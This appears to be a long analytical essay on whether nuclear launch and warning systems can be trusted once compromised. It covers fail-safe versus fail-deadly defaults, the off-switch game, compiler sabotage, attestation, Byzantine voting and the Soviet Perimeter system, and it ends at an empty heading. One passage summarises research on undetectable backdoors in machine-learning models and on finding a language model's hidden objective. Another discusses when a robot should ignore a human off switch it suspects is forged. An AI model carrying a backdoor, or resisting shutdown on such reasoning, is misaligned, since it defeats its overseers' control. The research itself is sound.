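The rule treats p as a fact about the world, but an enemy can manipulate the evidence used to estimate it. If a machine disables itself whenever it detects a possible break-in, an enemy can disarm it by planting signs of one, without gaining control. If the machine always keeps operating, an enemy who seizes it keeps control even after the owners notice something wrong.

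Choosing at random between the two responses does not necessarily help. Suppose the machine disables itself with probability q whenever suspicion arises. Faking suspicion costs the enemy k and gains it G if the machine shuts down, so it is worth trying if qG > k. Seizing the machine costs m and gains S if it carries on, so that is worth trying if (1 − q)S > m. To deter both, q has to be no more than k/G and no less than 1 − m/S. This is possible only if

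k/G + m/S ≥ 1.

If faking suspicion takes resources worth a tenth of what it gains, and seizing the machine takes resources worth six-tenths, no value of q deters both, because q would have to be at most 0.1 to deter the first and at least 0.4 to deter the second.

The owners can try to make the machine harder to seize, or they can reduce G, the enemy's gain from disarming it. If other forces would retaliate anyway, G might be ten times smaller, and the enemy would lose as much as it gained by faking suspicion. The machine could then disable itself whenever suspicion arose without giving the enemy a reason to fake it. Keeping the default secret is less dependable, since an intruder who can read the machine's software may find it there.

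### When it pays to defer to a person

Whether it helps to hand the decision to a person depends on who that person is and what they know. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version of this choice. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. Its designers built it to do what is best for the human, but it has only an uncertain estimate of how good the action would be.

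Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is worth 0.6, because that person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it does better if the action could turn out either good or bad.

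People make mistakes, of course. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 − e, which is better than acting at once only while e is below 40 per cent. For a robot whose estimate follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the advantage of deferring as

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's judgement, and the second is what it would lose if the overruling were random, as when lightning hits the off switch. Deferring is worthwhile when the first term is larger. The paper uses a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car as an example of someone the robot should not defer to.

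A broken communication link is like the lightning, because a burst pipe at headquarters is unrelated to whether retaliation is justified. A forged order is worse than a random signal, because the enemy wants to stop retaliation when it is justified and may want to provoke a launch when it is not. If an enemy controls the switch, E[π′] becomes negative, and the theorem implies that the robot does better to follow its own best guess.

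The value of deferring also depends on what a forger can do. If an enemy controls the answer with probability f and can both stop and authorise the action, deferring in the earlier example is worth 0.6 − f, which is better than acting only while f is below 40 per cent. If the enemy can add false stop orders but cannot block genuine ones, deferring is worth 0.6(1 − f), which is better than acting while f is below two-thirds. A machine can therefore accept a stop order on weaker proof than a launch order, provided that a false stop does not leave the country defenceless.

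The game also bears on the design of the human role, because a person improves the decision by knowing something the machine does not. A fictional case in War on the Rocks describes a warning operator whose new machine-learning tools hide the raw data and who has less than two minutes to report. If the tools have been deceived, his approval adds very little, whereas an officer with a separate phone line to a radar station might add a good deal.

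Later work supports the original emphasis on uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is too uncertain becomes ineffective.

None of these results covers a robot whose objectives an intruder has rewritten. Such a robot may not respond to the person, so the off switch has to work without relying on the software it is meant to stop.

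### Waiting, partial shutdown and separate forces

Waiting is useful if new evidence arrives by a route that the intruder does not control. In the earlier example, two sensors agree but leave only a 49 per cent chance of a real attack. A third sensor of the same quality, which the common cause cannot affect, would raise that chance to 99.9 per cent if it also reported an attack and lower it to about 1 per cent if it detected nothing.

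Barrett suggests letting Russia put launch sensors on or near American missile silos, which could provide such evidence. The United States also has satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and Hayes notes that these provide a separate way to confirm that somebody has used a nuclear weapon. Their evidence comes too late for a country that wants to launch its ICBMs before they are destroyed, but a country that relies on submarines can wait for it.

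In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) modelled four policies, including launch on impact and launch under attack, and argued that the choice between them depends partly on how reliable the warning is. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* examines an intelligence analyst who must either raise the alarm or wait for more signals, which may be independent or correlated. Waiting helps much less if the signals are correlated, because the next one may repeat the same error. If the enemy knows how long the defender will wait, it will try to complete its attack within that time.

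A partial shutdown removes the machine's most dangerous powers and leaves the rest. Engineers might physically disconnect a suspect computer from the launch circuit but let it continue to display sensor data. Suppose this reduces u from 0.05 to 0.005 and does a fifth as much harm as losing the whole machine.

| Response, with p = 0.2, a = 0.02 and L = 1 | Expected cost if D = 1 | Expected cost if D = 0.1 |
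|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Disable completely | 0.0160 | 0.0016 |
| Disconnect from the launch circuit only | 0.0042 | 0.0013 |

On these numbers, partial shutdown is the best response in both cases. It loses this advantage if the disconnection is only a setting in the compromised software, or if the false data on the display can still persuade a person to launch.

A country can also give separate forces different defaults. It might lock its silo missiles on suspicion and leave its submarines able to fire on a valid order. Faked grounds for suspicion would then disable only the silo missiles, and an intruder who seized the silo computers would not gain control of the submarines. The forces need different software, codes and communication links, or one intrusion could defeat both defaults. Adding forces also raises the risk of accidental war, because any one of them could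 launch by mistake. If each of two independent forces has a 1 per cent chance of wrongful launch, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is almost 2 per cent.

### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

An inadvertent nuclear war starts when a country mistakenly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of this between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the events that could cause it. The analyst adds the rates of events when any one of them is enough, and multiplies by the probability of each condition when several must hold together.

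For a crisis, a simplified version of the calculation is:

yearly rate of mistaken launch = share of the year in crisis × yearly rate of serious false warnings × chance that a warning reaches the leader as an apparent attack × chance that the leader launches.

The model's inputs vary greatly in quality. Its false-alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983. The model assumes these rates still apply and uses them for both countries. It sets the most likely rate of crises at one in fifty years, counting only the Cuban Missile Crisis, and assumes each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. Decision times come from earlier studies, and the most likely value is effectively zero for a submarine attack on Russia.

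The chance that a leader would launch after a false warning is mostly a guess. Barrett and colleagues found no historical case of a leader considering a launch after a false warning during a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one-half. They had one case from a calm period, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. Updating the same assumption with that case lowers the average to one-third.

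The model drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges.

| Yearly chance of inadvertent war | Mistaken launch possible at any time | Mistaken launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

If launches are possible at any time, the median implies about a 30 per cent chance of war over forty years, and the ends of the range imply less than 1 per cent and about 95 per cent. The absence of such a war narrows this range only a little. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one would justify rejecting an average estimate above 8 per cent a year, but it would not rule out their own estimate of 2 per cent or one close to zero.

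The result depends heavily on how often leaders are assumed to launch. If leaders in a crisis would launch on 1 per cent of apparent attacks instead of an average of 50 per cent, the mean for the crisis-only version would fall roughly fiftyfold, to about 0.02 per cent a year. The authors advise readers to give more weight to ranges and overall trends than to specific values.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If both lowered their alert levels half the time, the median would fall to 0.5 per cent, although this follows almost directly from the assumption that a country on lowered alert does not launch. Both comparisons leave out any change in the risk of deliberate attack. A Hudson Institute study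 of decision time describes a tension between reducing that risk and reducing the risk of accidents.

Other estimates provide little independent confirmation. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, put the yearly chance of deterrence failing from all causes at about 1 per cent, but Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from his work. *WHAT ARE THE ODDS* (2018) applies Bayesian methods to three pathways to nuclear war and finds a combined probability that is "quite high", but it too starts from assumed prior probabilities. Barrett later drew fault trees for a false warning, the escalation of a conventional war and an error by Russia's Perimeter system, but did not quantify them.

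Forgery is a particular problem for these models. Barrett and colleagues assume that false warnings arrive at random, though they acknowledge that terrorists might time an attack for a crisis. At the model's most likely crisis rate, a forged warning sent at a random moment has about a 1 in 850 chance of falling in a crisis. An intruder with lasting access could wait for a crisis to begin, which in the model has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year.

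## Whether a machine can show that it has not been compromised

An intruder who plans to wait for a crisis must stay hidden until then, which gives the machine's owners time to look for tampering. The simplest method is to run the machine's own diagnostic tests. These are good at finding broken parts, because hardware faults are not designed to evade detection. But an intruder who controls the software can fake a normal result on every test, much as Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while it damaged Iran's centrifuges.

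Suppose the owners put the chance of compromise at 20 per cent, and that a sound machine passes its self-test 99 per cent of the time while a compromised one always passes. After a pass, the chance of compromise is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99), or 20.2 per cent. The pass gives no reassurance, since it slightly raises the chance of compromise. A useful check has to depend on something the intruder does not control.

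### Thompson's compiler

One check is to have people read the program. Programmers write it as source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into an executable, the instructions that the computer runs. Reviewers usually read only the source code and assume that the executable does the same thing.

Ken Thompson showed how that assumption can fail in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it made the program accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. But the compiler also translated its own source code, so Thompson added a second alteration that detected when this was happening and put both alterations into the new copy. He could then restore the original source code,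 and the compiler built from it would still be corrupted and would still produce a corrupted login program.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". His example was a compiler, but he could have used any program that handles other programs, or a processor's microcode, where he thought a well-hidden alteration would be almost impossible to find.

Accounts differ on whether anyone detected Thompson's compromised compiler. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that he planted it on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. According to thaliaarchi's online notes, *Trusting Trust*, a programmer there noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it translated itself, and rebuilt it. If the notes are right, a small mistake in the hidden code exposed it. Criminals have since used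 a cruder version of the method. Wheeler describes a virus found in 2009 that infected compilers for the Delphi programming language, which then infected every program they produced.

### Why no scanner finds everything

Owners can also scan the executables for malicious code, but Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no scanner can always be right. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs. For any scanner, an attacker could write a program that runs the scanner on itself, then infects other programs if the scanner declares it clean and does nothing if the scanner calls it a virus, so the scanner is wrong either way.

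Cohen pointed out that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, although no scheme can detect every virus. David Evans makes a similar point in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), where he argues for methods that work well in practice even if none can work in theory. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists detecting behaviour that appears only after a trigger among the problems that no general procedure can solve. This kind of sabotage is the most relevant to a launch system, because a saboteur could make the first real attack warning the trigger.

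A scanner can avoid missing viruses if its owners accept false alarms. In the extreme case, the machine runs only programs on a short approved list. That would be intolerable on an office computer, but a launch computer may run the same few programs for years. Cohen also concluded that protection from viruses was possible only in systems that limit the sharing of information, allow no sharing, or cannot run general-purpose programs. He thought only limited sharing was of practical interest to society, but a military designer can consider all three restrictions. An approved list does not help against Thompson's method, because the approved program is itself corrupted.

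Cohen warned that a virus can reinfect newly cleaned programs if the system keeps running during repair. He thought the virus probably could not be removed without some loss of service, unless the clean-up could spread faster than the virus. The owners of a suspect launch computer may therefore have to switch it off to repair it, and accept the risk of an attack while it is off.

### Checking one compiler with another

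Wheeler offers a partial answer to Thompson, called diverse double-compiling. It tests whether a compiler's executable really matches its source code. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was made by translating its own source code, and the test has three steps:

1. Use a different, trusted compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler.
2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
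3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The two compilers choose different machine instructions, so the product of step 1 will not look like the suspect compiler. But it should behave the same way, because both come from the same source code. When it translates that source code in step 2, it should therefore produce an identical file. If the suspect compiler contains something missing from the source code, the files will differ.

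Wheeler formally proved that, under certain assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to the source code. He also tried the test on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a deliberately corrupted compiler, whose corruption the test detected.

The trusted compiler can be slow or have unrelated faults, but it must contain nothing hidden that would affect the test. Both compilers must interpret the programming language in the same way, and the suspect compiler must always give the same output for the same input. The file under test must also be the one the computer runs. Wheeler notes that a corrupted operating system could run one file and supply a clean copy when somebody tried to read it. His remedy is to shut the system down and read the storage directly.

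Wheeler argues that if the owners used the trusted compiler for everything, an attacker would corrupt that one instead. If they use it only as a check, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers in ways that produce exactly the same result. The owners can repeat the test with several compilers and keep one of them secret until they need it. The defender then has the unusual advantage of having to protect only one compiler, while the attacker has to corrupt every compiler that might be used in the test.

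The source code may be malicious even if the programs match, so it still has to be reviewed. Some of Wheeler's examples show that such review can be uneven. In 2003 somebody tried to add a back door to Linux with two lines of code that looked like an ordinary typing slip, but the project's tools flagged the unauthorised change and developers soon recognised the attack. Borland's Interbase database was sold for years with a hidden account that gave full control to anyone who knew the password. Outside programmers found the account less than six months after the source code became public, but few outsiders will ever read the code of a nuclear command system.

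### Measured boot and remote attestation

Diverse double-compiling checks a program before anyone installs it. To find out what a machine in service is running, engineers use measured boot, which records each program as the machine starts, and remote attestation, which reports that record to another computer. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program that the manufacturer has fixed in place.
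2. Before starting the next program, this code computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes. It sends the hash to a separate security chip.
3. The chip combines the hash h with the value R already in its register, using R_new = H(R_old ‖ h). Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that the chip joins the two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it.
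4. Each program measures the next one in the same way before starting it, up to the operating system and sometimes beyond.
5. Another computer, the verifier, sends a new random number. The security chip signs this number and the register's value with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with the one that approved software would produce.

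A corrupted program cannot remove itself from the record, because the hash goes into the chip before the program starts. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an answer recorded when the machine was clean. The verifier also needs to know which machine the chip is in, or a corrupted machine could pass the question to a clean one and return its answer.

If all this works, the verifier can confirm which code the machine loaded when it last started, but not whether that code is sound. An intruder who exploits a flaw after startup may take over the running program without changing the register. If a corrupted compiler built the approved software, the owners will have recorded the altered version's hash as correct, so it will match. Attestation also does not check whether the incoming radar data are true.

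Attestation is still better evidence than a self-test. Suppose 80 per cent of compromised machines fail it and 99 per cent of sound ones pass. If the chance of compromise was 20 per cent beforehand, a pass lowers it to about 5 per cent and a failure raises it to about 95 per cent. With the earlier illustrative figures, a country with no other forces would switch the machine off if the chance of compromise were above 29 per cent, so a pass would justify leaving it on. A country with secure submarines had a threshold of about 4 per cent and might still switch it off.

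Measured boot only keeps a record. A related method, secure boot, stops the machine from starting a program that lacks an approved signature. This is a simple form of self-disabling, and an enemy who knows about it might disable the machine by damaging one file.

Both methods rely on the security chip, the fixed program that runs first and the companies that made them. Some chips erase their keys if somebody opens them, but this does not protect against a change made in the factory. Wheeler considers using his comparison test on chips and finds it much harder than with software. Comparing two chips might require an electron microscope, and because real chips have small defects, the comparison could show differences that don't matter. Contracts may also prevent the designers from seeing exactly what the factory put on the chip. Even a successful test applies only to the chip tested, and another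 from the same batch could be different.

### Voting among machines

Engineers can use several machines and follow the majority instead of trying to prove that one machine is sound. But a compromised machine may vote wrongly or, worse, send different messages to different machines so that the sound ones no longer agree with each other.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out how many machines a system needs to reach agreement when some of them are compromised. The US Army's ballistic missile defence programme partly funded the research. The paper describes the machines as generals camped around a city, some of whom are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who then tell one another what they received. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

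With three generals and one traitor, it is impossible to guarantee both that loyal lieutenants agree and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". The first lieutenant receives the same messages whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who heard "retreat" has to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants then do different things.

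Adding a fourth general solves the problem, because each lieutenant can then take the majority of three messages, one directly from the commander and one from each of the other two lieutenants.

| Traitor | Orders the commander sends to lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 | What the loyal lieutenants have after exchanging messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3, who reports "retreat" | attack, attack, attack | attack, attack, retreat | Lieutenants 1 and 2 attack, as ordered |
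| The commander | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat | All three attack |
| The commander | attack, retreat, nothing | attack, retreat, retreat | All three retreat |

In the last row, a lieutenant who receives no order treats the silence as an order to retreat, the default that Lamport and colleagues chose. The mathematics would work equally well with "attack" as the default. In a launch system, the choice of default would determine whether the design is fail-safe or fail-deadly.

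If messages carry no signatures, withstanding f compromised machines takes at least 3f + 1 machines in total, so withstanding one takes four and withstanding two takes seven. The number of messages grows much faster. The basic method uses 9 messages to settle one order among four machines and 156 among seven.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the need for so many machines. With three generals, the second lieutenant could not invent an order from the commander. If the second lieutenant produced a signed "retreat" and the first held a signed "attack", both would know the commander was the traitor. But an intruder who steals a machine's signing key can forge that machine's orders.

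The method assumes that messages arrive within a known time, so that a machine can tell when one is missing. Damaged links may make this timing hard to guarantee during a nuclear attack. Lamport and colleagues count a broken link as a faulty machine, so a system built to withstand one faulty machine might have no protection left against a compromised one after losing a single cable.

The computers can also agree on false information. If the commander in the table were a compromised radar station that reported a missile to two computers and nothing to the third, all three would agree that there was a missile, even if there were none. Lamport and colleagues use missile defence as an example and recommend several radars as well as several computers.

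### Programs that fail together

A system designed to tolerate one compromised machine among four offers little protection if all four run the same software, because an intruder who finds a flaw in one can use it against the rest. Having a separate team write each machine's software, which engineers call N-version programming, should help. Engineers analysing this method usually assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

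In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 versions of a program that had to read simulated radar reflections, decide whether they came from a threatening object and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran one million tests on all 27 and compared the answers with those of another program that they had checked extensively.

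Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have, with eight failing at once on some tests. Every program was correct more than 99 per cent of the time, so if failures were independent, the chance of eight or more failing together even once in a million tests would be less than 1 in 4,000. The researchers' own statistical analysis, which the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes, rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

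Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, because people working separately tend to make the same mistakes on the harder parts of a problem. Most of the students had only a few months' work experience, and the experiment used only one problem, so the results can't give the failure rate of a professional military system. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

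Later work supports the main finding. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that using several different versions is somewhat more reliable than using one, but that the size of the gain is hard to establish because the versions do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for extremely reliable systems. Such systems fail so rarely that testing would take far too long to show how often two versions fail together.

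The experiment measured unintentional mistakes. A saboteur might find it harder to corrupt several different programs than one, but could look for a weakness in something they all share, such as the specification, the compiler or the chip. Wheeler argues that the results do not undermine his test, because two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying sabotage by accident. He relies on differences between the compilers to expose a deliberate change, which is much easier than preventing every shared mistake.

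When different versions of a program disagree, the system needs a default action. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnected the computers that controlled the wing flaps and slats, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. A launch system can hold fire when its programs disagree, but this is as safe as a red signal only if the country can still retaliate after an attack.

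### Models that nobody can read

Reviewers can try to check a conventional program by reading its code. A machine-learning model's behaviour may depend on millions or billions of numbers set by training on examples, and nobody can work out what the model will do by reading them. This could matter for nuclear warning if the military carries out plans to use AI to combine data from many sensors.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer, such as a bank that wants to classify loan applications, who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company could include a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get whatever answer they want by making tiny changes to an application. A similar backdoor in a missile-warning system might let somebody with access to the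 sensor data hide a launch or fake one.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any classifier can have a backdoored version that nobody without the key could feasibly distinguish from the original by trying inputs and looking at the answers. They also prove that, for certain simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who has the training data and every number in the model. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor, because the altered inputs that trigger it almost never occur in normal data.

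Both proofs, like much of modern cryptography, assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. The stronger result has not been proved for the large neural networks in common use, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. A real saboteur may also be less skilled than the one in the proof. Inspection may therefore catch some backdoors, but a clean inspection cannot guarantee that a model has none.

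In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, did not. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in language models. It needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. Success against examples that researchers planted is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often such methods would miss a backdoor that a capable state had designed to evade them.

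Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The customer could demand proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure, including a fair source of random numbers. This requires much more computing and is harder to arrange if the customer relies on the company's expertise to choose the procedure. The customer could train the model a little more after delivery, but some backdoors survive this. Adding random noise to the inputs can work if the customer knows how much an attacker might secretly change them. But an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it, and enough noise to defeat any backdoor might make the model useless.

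### Relying on simpler parts

All these checks move trust from one component to another. Wheeler's test relies on a second compiler, attestation relies on a chip and its manufacturer, and voting relies on the machines not sharing a weakness. Moving trust is worthwhile if the new component is easier to inspect, or if an enemy would have to corrupt it separately.

The best argument for using old, simple or non-digital parts in a launch system is that people can check them more thoroughly. A mechanical switch has few places where anything could be hidden, and Wheeler notes that people can often examine large physical components directly. Engineers can also test a simple circuit completely if it has no memory. A circuit with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 possible combinations, which a computer can try almost instantly. With 64 inputs, testing every combination at a rate of a billion a second would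 take about 585 years. If the circuit has memory, its response may also depend on earlier inputs, so testing every combination once is not enough.

Old equipment may also be hard for attackers to reach. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its nuclear command network, and the officer in charge argued that nobody could hack a machine that had no internet address. Lacking an address rules out many attacks, but Stuxnet reached computers that had no internet connection.

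An old computer is not necessarily simple, however, and can be as hard to inspect as a new one, especially after the people who understood it have retired. Replacement parts may have to come from unfamiliar suppliers, which gives an enemy another way to compromise the machine. Many old designs lack modern digital signatures, so they may accept a forged message that a newer machine would reject. A non-digital sensor can avoid software attacks but still receive a false signal.

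A simple switch that physically disconnects a computer from the launch circuit until two people turn their keys can prevent the computer from launching by itself, whatever an intruder has done to its software. The switch provides strong negative control, though it somewhat weakens positive control, and engineers can test it without knowing anything about the computer. But it cannot be used to check whether a satellite has detected a real missile, so the people holding the keys may still depend on the suspect computer for their information.

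## Systems built to retaliate after the leadership is dead

In the 1970s, the engineers designing the Soviet Perimeter system had to decide how much of a retaliatory launch to leave to people. Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards feared "decapitation", an attack that could kill them within minutes. Many writers call Perimeter the Dead Hand, but some use that name only for an automatic trigger that may never have gone into service.

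Perimeter was a last resort in a system that normally left the launch decision to leaders in Moscow. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that in peacetime the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a missile warning, the leaders would issue a preliminary command, which connected the necessary links but launched nothing. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Perimeter was there in case those explosions killed them before they could give the order.

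### From a crisis to a launch

Perimeter is normally off, and the leadership has to activate it. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff, the highest military body, to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles. After receiving it, the bunker can issue a launch order by itself.

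Keeping Perimeter off protects against accidents in quiet times. When an interviewer asked General Varfolomei Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger it, he replied that it was off and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a 1995 study for the Pentagon). But leaders activate Perimeter because they fear an attack, and a forged missile warning could create that fear. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, they can even activate it before any sensor has detected an attack. An enemy planning a real attack would instead want Perimeter to stay off, and might try to block the activation message.

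After activation, sensors monitor the country for signs of nuclear explosions. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and overpressure (the sudden rise in air pressure from a blast), and other accounts add seismic shock. An earthquake shakes the ground but produces no radiation, so requiring several signals at once excludes most natural causes. It also excludes false missile tracks on radar, which produce none of these signals. An intruder in the computer that combines the sensor data could still fake an explosion.

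A real explosion does not prove that anyone has attacked, since a country's own warhead might detonate by accident. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident. Engineers could program a machine to retaliate only after several explosions, but they would have to choose the number in advance.

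The system then checks whether it can still reach the leadership. The most detailed public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who helped develop Perimeter and described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for a 2009 article in *Wired*. If the lines to the General Staff still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system would shut down. If the lines were dead, it would pass launch authority to the crew of a protected bunker.

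This check keeps the crew from acting while the leaders are alive and able to decide. But one bomb near Moscow could set off the explosion sensors and also cut the cables, leaving the leaders alive but unable to call, so the check is not independent of the sensors. Someone who had already faked the sensor readings would only need to jam the remaining links. An enemy who wanted to prevent retaliation could instead keep a line open with fake signals from a General Staff that no longer existed.

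Accounts differ on how much the bunker crew decides. David Hoffman has described three duty officers in a spherical underground bunker who would have to decide whether to launch. In Blair's 1993 account, a small team only has to "carry out certain mechanical procedures", and everything else is automatic. Officers who are free to refuse can stop a launch based on faulty sensor readings if they notice the fault. With no word from Moscow and the bunker sealed, they might have nothing else to check the readings against. Podvig says nobody outside knows how much autonomy the crew would have.

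If the crew goes ahead, Perimeter launches command missiles, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads. According to the 2001 chapter, these missiles broadcast the launch order and the unlock codes to the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. This gets the order through even if the attack has destroyed every cable and radio mast on the ground.

American intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984 but did not at first recognise what it was. As Blair reconstructs it, the General Staff sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station ordered the launch of a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test range. That missile relayed the order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The two launches were 40 minutes apart.

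Missiles in silos can fire on the broadcast signal without any action by their local crews. They can therefore launch even if those crews are dead, but this also removes the last people who might question a false order. The secrecy of the codes is the main remaining defence against a forged broadcast. An engineer told Podvig that the system's designers had aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could have confirmed by testing that they had met that target.

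### Built or only studied

The sources describe at least two ways of making Perimeter fully automatic. The 2001 chapter describes one that used a timer. A leader who saw the first signs of an attack would activate the system, which would launch the command missiles unless it received a stop order within a set period. The leader could cancel the launch after a false alarm, but anyone who blocked the stop order could have started a nuclear war. According to the chapter, the planners rejected this version because they might have been unable to stop it.

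The other version used the explosion sensors as the trigger. In September 1993 Viktor Surikov, formerly deputy director of a missile research institute, told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed it. His director and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

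Korobushin had said nearly the opposite nine months earlier. He told Hines that a system then in place would launch all the remaining missiles automatically, without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader and nuclear command centre had been destroyed. He had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, so he was in a position to know. But if Surikov was right, Korobushin had helped to stop the very trigger he told Hines existed.

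Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, summarise the rest of this testimony. General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser on doctrine, said that the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers but found them "too dangerous and unreliable". Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the party leadership on defence, supported Korobushin's account. Hines and colleagues usually tried to question witnesses separately so that they would not influence each other, but Kataev took part in Korobushin's interview, which was held in Kataev's office, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

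All of them also had reasons to slant their accounts. In 1992 a Russian general might have wanted retaliation to sound certain because his country's conventional forces were falling apart. Someone like Danilevich might have wanted the Soviet leadership to sound responsible. Surikov's account is harder to explain by such motives, since he was admitting that the General Staff had rejected his own design.

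Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s, which are better evidence than these memories. They discuss switching on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary about it, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. They also show that the idea had too little support among the leaders and that the system never operated in this mode. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

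On balance, the evidence favours a system in which people made the final decision. Blair himself later called Perimeter "semi-automatic". The witnesses also agree on much of the system. Accounts on both sides include the command missiles and the automatic firing of silo missiles, and Surikov denied only that the trigger was built. The 1984 test does not show what would have started the sequence, because it began with an order from the General Staff and there was no nuclear explosion for the sensors to detect.

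The authors draw on one another, so counting how many agree would be misleading. The notes to the 2001 chapter say there is "almost no information" about Russian command and control, and call Blair's work the fullest description available. They also cite Yarynich, and Podvig's 2025 paper cites him repeatedly. Much of the published account therefore comes from Blair and from Yarynich, who helped to build the system.

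### What is known of it today

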